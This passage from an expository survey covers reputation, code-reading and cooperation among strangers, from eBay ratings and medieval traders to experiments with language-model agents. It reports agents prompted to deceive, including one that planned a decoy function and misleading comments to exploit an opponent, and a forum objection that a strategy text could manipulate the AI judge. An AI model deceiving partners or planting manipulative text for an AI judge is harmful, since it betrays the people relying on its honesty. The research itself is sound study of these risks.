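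This premium gives a seller a reason to be honest, because she would lose it if she cheated and had to start again under a new name. Suppose she could save 80% of the price once by not sending a buyer the goods. She would then lose 8% of the price on each later sale, so cheating wouldn't pay if she expected at least ten more sales of the same size. A seller who plans to leave the market after the next few sales has no such reason to be honest. The experiment measured how buyers respond to a reputation, but not how many sellers stay honest because of it.

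A second part of the study compared new sellers with and without a few negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay, possibly because buyers already distrusted all new sellers. Ratings also leave out many bad experiences. Users who received a negative rating often gave one in return, which discouraged honest criticism. In early data, less than half a percent of ratings were negative.

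### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They often relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily steal from them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif argued from the traders' surviving letters that they kept agents honest by sharing information and agreeing never to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. If such an agent later traded as a merchant himself, other agents could cheat him without losing their own reputation.

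The second rule is standing, as later described in Kandori's theorem and its successors. A merchant needed to know both that an agent had cheated and whom he had cheated. Bolton and colleagues therefore treat the letters as a historical example of a second-order record, and they take their own results as a sign that such a system could work in other times and cultures.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012. They argued that the letters contain no good evidence that the whole group shunned cheats, and that the merchants relied on courts and legal contracts as well as reputation. Greif replied in the same year that the legal system played only a marginal role in relations between merchants and agents.

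Even if both sides agreed on how to read the letters, they couldn't determine from them what kept agents honest. Letters about a dishonest agent show that merchants passed on information, but not whether other agents stayed honest because they feared exclusion or the courts, or because of family and religious ties. There is also no similar group without letters to compare these merchants with. And if the threat of exclusion worked perfectly, nobody would cheat, so the letters would contain no cases of punishment.

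The anonymous strangers in Duffy and Ochs's experiment didn't cooperate through contagion, so Duffy and Ochs think medieval trade more likely depended on institutions that made reputations public. Their results do cast doubt on contagion as an explanation, but players who saw their partner's last action didn't cooperate much either.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Anyone can inspect a contract's code before dealing with it, and the network guarantees that this code runs. Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange two digital currencies. Each sends a deposit to a contract, which swaps the deposits if both arrive before a deadline and otherwise returns them. If only one of them pays, neither gains or loses anything except fees, so the contract removes the temptation to cheat and the risk of being cheated.

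The two strangers don't need to know each other's histories or expect to deal with each other again. But their contract depends on deposits rather than on the other player's source code. It works best when everything of value is on the blockchain. If Bob is selling a bicycle, somebody has to report honestly whether he delivered it, because the contract has no way to verify that.

Contracts can also respond to each other's code. On Ethereum, the best-known platform of this kind, a contract can obtain a short fingerprint of another contract's code and compare it with a known one, which is all CliqueBot needs. However, many contracts contain only a few lines that forward every request to a second contract, which an administrator can replace. Two such forwarding contracts can have identical code and still behave differently, so a CliqueBot that checks only the forwarding code could cooperate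 with a defector.

People may also fail to understand code they are free to read. In 2016 thousands of people invested in The DAO, a fund run by a public smart contract on Ethereum. An attacker noticed that the program sent out money before it updated the balance, and withdrew the same funds repeatedly. The attacker took digital currency worth more than $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the ledger and return the money. The guarantee that the code would run as written therefore depended on users continuing to accept the results.

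The widespread use of smart contracts shows that strangers will trade through published programs. It can't show how much of their trust comes from being able to read the code, because automatic execution and deposits also protect them. Separating these effects would require comparing contracts that run equally reliably and hold the same deposits but differ in whether users can read the code.

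## Experiments with language models

The investors in The DAO could read its code but overlooked the flaw in it. A sound proof search doesn't make such mistakes, but it usually takes far too long. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code, might offer a compromise. They can read an unfamiliar program in seconds and predict what it will do, though they can be wrong. They can also read a partner's record or a strategy written in ordinary language.

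### Predicting cooperation from code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand other people's strategies. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public library. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 use random numbers. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

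Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested masked code, without comments or meaningful class names, and obfuscated code, in which random strings replace almost every name, because a name such as "TitForTat" could reveal the answer. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 87.6% of cases on the original code, 88% on masked code and 84.2% on obfuscated code. Weaker models needed to reason step by step before answering. On the original code, Mistral Small was right 79.7% of the time with this reasoning and 40.2% without it, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

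The models were less accurate on programs that use random numbers, but this may be partly due to how the correct answers were determined. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds about 60% of the time. If the correct answer came from a single run, even a model that understood the program perfectly would be wrong about it in about 40% of cases.

We can calculate how accurate a reader has to be to support cooperation in a single round. Suppose Alice's program asks a model what Bob's program will do and copies the predicted action. The model is right with probability a, whatever Bob's program does. Bob then gets a − (1 − a)l on average if his program cooperates and (1 − a)(1 + g) if it defects. Cooperating is at least as good for him if

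a ≥ (1 + g + l)/(2 + g + l),

which is 5/7, or about 71%, in the running example. An accuracy of 88% would be more than enough.

However, Bob can choose his program, and he would look for one that the model gets wrong, whereas the people who wrote the library had no reason to mislead a reader. The test also covers only one kind of opponent, an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat and CooperateBot both cooperate with it for ten rounds, so correct answers for both don't show that the model can distinguish them, even though only tit-for-tat punishes defection. And because the programs in the library respond to past moves and not to code, the model never has to predict a program that reads another program.

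### Agents that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let pairs of agents write their own programs. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each pair met ten times. Before each meeting, each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of the base game. The researchers repeated this in ten independent runs for each pairing.

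When an agent wrote its program, it could see the opponent's program from the previous meeting, but not the one the opponent was writing at the same time. The new programs received each other's code only when they ran. By then the language model was no longer involved, and the programs had to analyse the code with simple tools such as text searches. The model could therefore read only code that the opponent might already have replaced.

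The agents played two games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which rescale to g = 1 and l = 0.5. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

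Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions:

- Payoff maximisers should get the highest score they can and defend it.
- Cooperative agents should also aim for a high score, but by cooperating where possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent. They may defend themselves.
- Deceptive agents should aim for a high score and may mislead the opponent, including through the way they write their code.

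Cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents all earned the most against cooperative agents, who lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds. Deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents in either the Coin Game or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

GPT-4o classified the programs, and by its classifications the deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent followed a simple rule and could be predicted one move ahead. It planned to exploit this and to hide the prediction behind a decoy function and misleading comments. But the finished program contained neither, partly because the instructions for the coding step ruled out comments. Its function names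 were vague, but a careful reader could have understood the program.

Misleading code also works only on opponents that rely on reading it, and the programs soon stopped doing so. They analysed the opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. The agents played ten rounds per meeting and met the same opponent ten times, so they were in effect playing a repeated game between fixed partners. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what strangers could achieve in a single round by reading code.

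A smaller experiment in the same study tested whether programs can recognise a similar partner when the code isn't identical. DeepSeek-V3 wrote two programs independently, following instructions to judge the opponent by how similar its code was. In ten runs of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout. However, the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat if the code was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would cooperate in every round without comparing any code.

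Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated the average payoff of each kind of agent against each of the others, then used replicator dynamics to find out which kinds would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable populations, one entirely cooperative and one entirely deceptive, so the outcome depended on the starting shares.

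These populations are defined by the instructions the researchers gave the agents rather than by fixed programs, so a "deceptive" population can be stable even if its members mostly cooperate with each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the stable states approximate program equilibria. Each kind of agent only had to do better than the other two, not better than every possible program.

### A model in place of a proof search

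Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, propose using a language model as an "approximate interpreter" of the opponent's code. Instead of searching for a proof, as FairBot does, o4-mini reads the opponent's program and writes a program that should be the best reply to it:

1. Both players start with some program.
2. The model reads the second player's program and writes a reply for the first player.
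3. The computer runs the reply. If it crashes, the model receives the error message. If it works, the two programs play several games, and the model receives a full account of the moves and payoffs.
4. An automatic procedure uses this feedback to improve the model's instructions, and the model tries again.
5. After several attempts, it is the second player's turn to reply. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

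Lin and colleagues tested this only in games where both players want the same thing. In the Climbing Game, for example, each player chooses one of three actions. Both get 11 if they both choose the first, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The model found the best outcome immediately in this game and in a simpler coordination game, and after one revision in a third game. The programs did less well in a game where players collect food together on a grid. Some attempts came close to the best known result, but average performance varied widely and dropped in the later stages.

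None of these games gives players a reason to cheat, and the method as described would probably not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program that the model writes doesn't read the opponent's code when it runs, so the best reply to it is DefectBot. To sustain cooperation, the programs would have to read each other's code while they run. A program could call a language model to do this, but it would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because the model's judgement of the opponent's code can be wrong.

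### Strategies in ordinary language

If a language model has to interpret the players' code, they can describe their strategies in ordinary language instead. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a forum post from November 2025, invited people to submit such descriptions. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Here, each decision also depends on the text of the other player's strategy. In an early version, used in *Round 13* for example, the dictator could divide 60 units freely. In the later version, the dictator either shares them equally or takes them all.

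*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament with nine strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 read the texts of both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Every player was the dictator once against each strategy, including a copy of its own. A player's payoff from v units was ln(1 + v), so the second 30 units were worth much less than the first 30. Together, the two decisions between a pair of players form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which g and l are both about 0.25. The table gives average payoffs on the usual scale, where mutual sharing is worth 1 and mutual taking 0.

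| Strategy | When it shares | Shares with (of 9) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the other would share with it | 8 | 0.89 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the other is cooperative but not too generous to exploiters | 3 | 0.89 |
| Chivalry | If the other would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 0.83 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the other follows a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 0.78 |
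| Anti-exploiter | If the other seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 0.75 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the other would share among themselves | 8 | 0.75 |
| Intelligence | If the other's choice depends on its partner in a non-trivial way | 7 | 0.64 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 0.45 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 0.14 |

Several of these strategies resemble programs from the theorems and simulations. Mirror is based on the same idea as FairBot. Like PrudentBot, Cooperation coalition does not share with unconditional cooperators, and Chivalry uses TitForTatBot's rule. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it.

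Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, but the texts of two Mirrors allow either mutual sharing or mutual taking. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted them as sharing, so this result depends on the model used to interpret the strategies.

*Round 45* of the tournament shows how much judgement these decisions require. Anti-exploiter had to decide whether to share with Intelligence. The model reasoned that Intelligence shares with a broad class of players and could count as cooperative, so it decided to share. Another reader might have objected that Intelligence also shares with clever exploiters. For example, it shares with Cooperation coalition, which takes everything from it.

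Despite such borderline cases, different models mostly made the same decisions. Glass had two newer models repeat the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original judge in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. A safety filter mistakenly blocked eight of Fable 5's decisions, all involving Chivalry's text, and an older model made them instead.

Players also benefit from writing strategies that are easy to understand. A player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. It therefore loses much more if other players misread its cooperative strategy than if the strategy misjudges one of them.

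Glass also calculated which strategies would prevail under strong selection. Selfish almost disappeared. From about 80% of the starting mixtures, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population. From the other 20%, Chivalry survived instead of Cooperation coalition, as did Generous, which Chivalry protected. As in the simulations with hand-written programs, these results depend on which strategies the researcher includes.

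A reader of the forum post raised a more basic objection, that the most successful entry might be a text that manipulates the model that carries out the strategies into favouring its author, whatever the other strategy says. The reply was that a person reviews all the strategies and rejects clear attempts at manipulation. The reader suggested going back to programs, but was told that analysing programs with programs had proved unworkable.

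### Records of past giving

Experiments with visible histories need no referee, because the computer reports what each agent did. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied groups of 12 agents that all ran on the same model. In each round, the agents were paired, and one agent in each pair could give any part of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. If both agents in a pair chose whether to give one unit, the payoffs would form a Prisoner's Dilemma with g = l = 1.

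Before deciding, the donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away when it was last a donor. The donor also saw what the recipient's partner in that earlier round had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The donor could therefore tell whether the recipient had refused to help a generous agent or a selfish one.

After 12 rounds, the half of the agents with the most resources survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. In a second version, donors could also give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

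| Model | Trend over ten generations | Change in donations per generation, best run | Meetings with punishment | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation rose in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% | Resources rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little reliable change | +1.23% | 14.29% | Resources fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | Cooperation fell in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

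The two Claude groups that failed to cooperate gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation, while the three that succeeded gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation takes off only above some initial level. With five groups, however, the three successful ones would have the three highest starting values by chance one time in ten.

It is also doubtful that punishment itself made the Claude agents more cooperative. They used it in about one meeting in 1,700, so either the possibility of punishment was enough to change their strategies, or the improvement was due to chance.

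When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation rose less among the Claude agents and not at all among the Gemini agents. This fits the theory, since at g = l second-order records can support cooperation in a strict equilibrium but first-order records can't. It is also similar to what Bolton and colleagues found with people. But Vallinder and Hughes point out that an agent who sees a longer chain of donations also learns more about how generous the group is in general, which could also explain the difference.

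Cooperation might even have increased without the records. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. If a model tends to make each strategy it rewrites slightly more generous, donations will rise even if survival is random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a neutral condition without selection for comparison and by not telling the agents the rules of the market, so that they can't plan for them.

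### How models judge a record

*SODE* (2026) looks more closely at how models respond to reputation by showing them a public score for their partner, much like the image scores of Nowak and Sigmund. Both chat models and reasoning models generally cooperated more with partners who had higher scores. The reasoning models also cooperated more when their own choice was public, at almost every level of the partner's score, while the chat models did so less reliably. This suggests that the reasoning models take the effect on their own reputation into account, or at least imitate people who do.

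*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) replaces the score with public gossip. Its self-interested agents play a donation game in which no pair meets more than once, so they learn about a partner only from what others report. These reports can be mistaken or dishonest, unlike a record kept by a computer.

Language models can also assign reputations. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) studies them as judges of people's cooperation. Such a judge has to decide whether to excuse someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation, which is where image scoring and standing differ.

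*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies groups of more than two and finds that language models tended to be too forgiving as judges. Even when the researchers gave them moral background, the models strongly preferred cooperative actions and hesitated to approve of punishment when free riding first appeared. If a marketplace let such a model write its ratings, a trader who refused to deal with a known cheat might lose her good reputation, and the ratings would have the same weakness as a first-order record.

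### Familiar games and changing instructions

Language models' training data contains many discussions of tit-for-tat and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Axelrod library is public too, and renaming its variables leaves the structure of each program unchanged. An agent that cooperates may therefore be repeating a textbook recommendation rather than working out what would increase its payoff. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chose the Coin Game partly because it has no such well-known strategies, and in that game the payoff maximisers displaced the cooperative agents. But the Coin Game is also harder to program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

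Changing g and l separately would be a better test, because the theorems predict an effect that isn't part of the usual advice about the Prisoner's Dilemma. With first-order records, cooperation should be easier to sustain when g is below l. Vallinder and Hughes varied the payoffs by multiplying donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, and the three models still differed in the same way. But g and l were still equal to each other, at 2 with the lower multiplier and 0.5 with the higher one, so the experiment didn't test what happens when g is below or above l.

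Instructions also have a large effect. The cooperative and deceptive agents in the program games were the same model, Kimi K2, with different prompts. The results show how Kimi K2 follows those prompts, but not which goals an agent would have if its owner simply asked it to trade. Vallinder and Hughes likewise told their agents to collect as many units as possible, and did not search systematically for prompts that might have made Gemini or GPT-4o cooperate.

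Most of these models are also old as of October 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024, and Kimi K2 and o4-mini from 2025. Newer models would probably predict the library programs more accurately, but would also be better at writing code that others misread. We can't tell from the older results which effect would be larger.

In the program games and the donor game, both sides also ran on the same model. Two copies of a model tend to write similar programs and interpret a text the same way, which helps them cooperate. The agents of two real strangers may run on models from different companies. The agreement between the judges in Glass's tournament is encouraging, but those models were interpreting short texts written to be understood.
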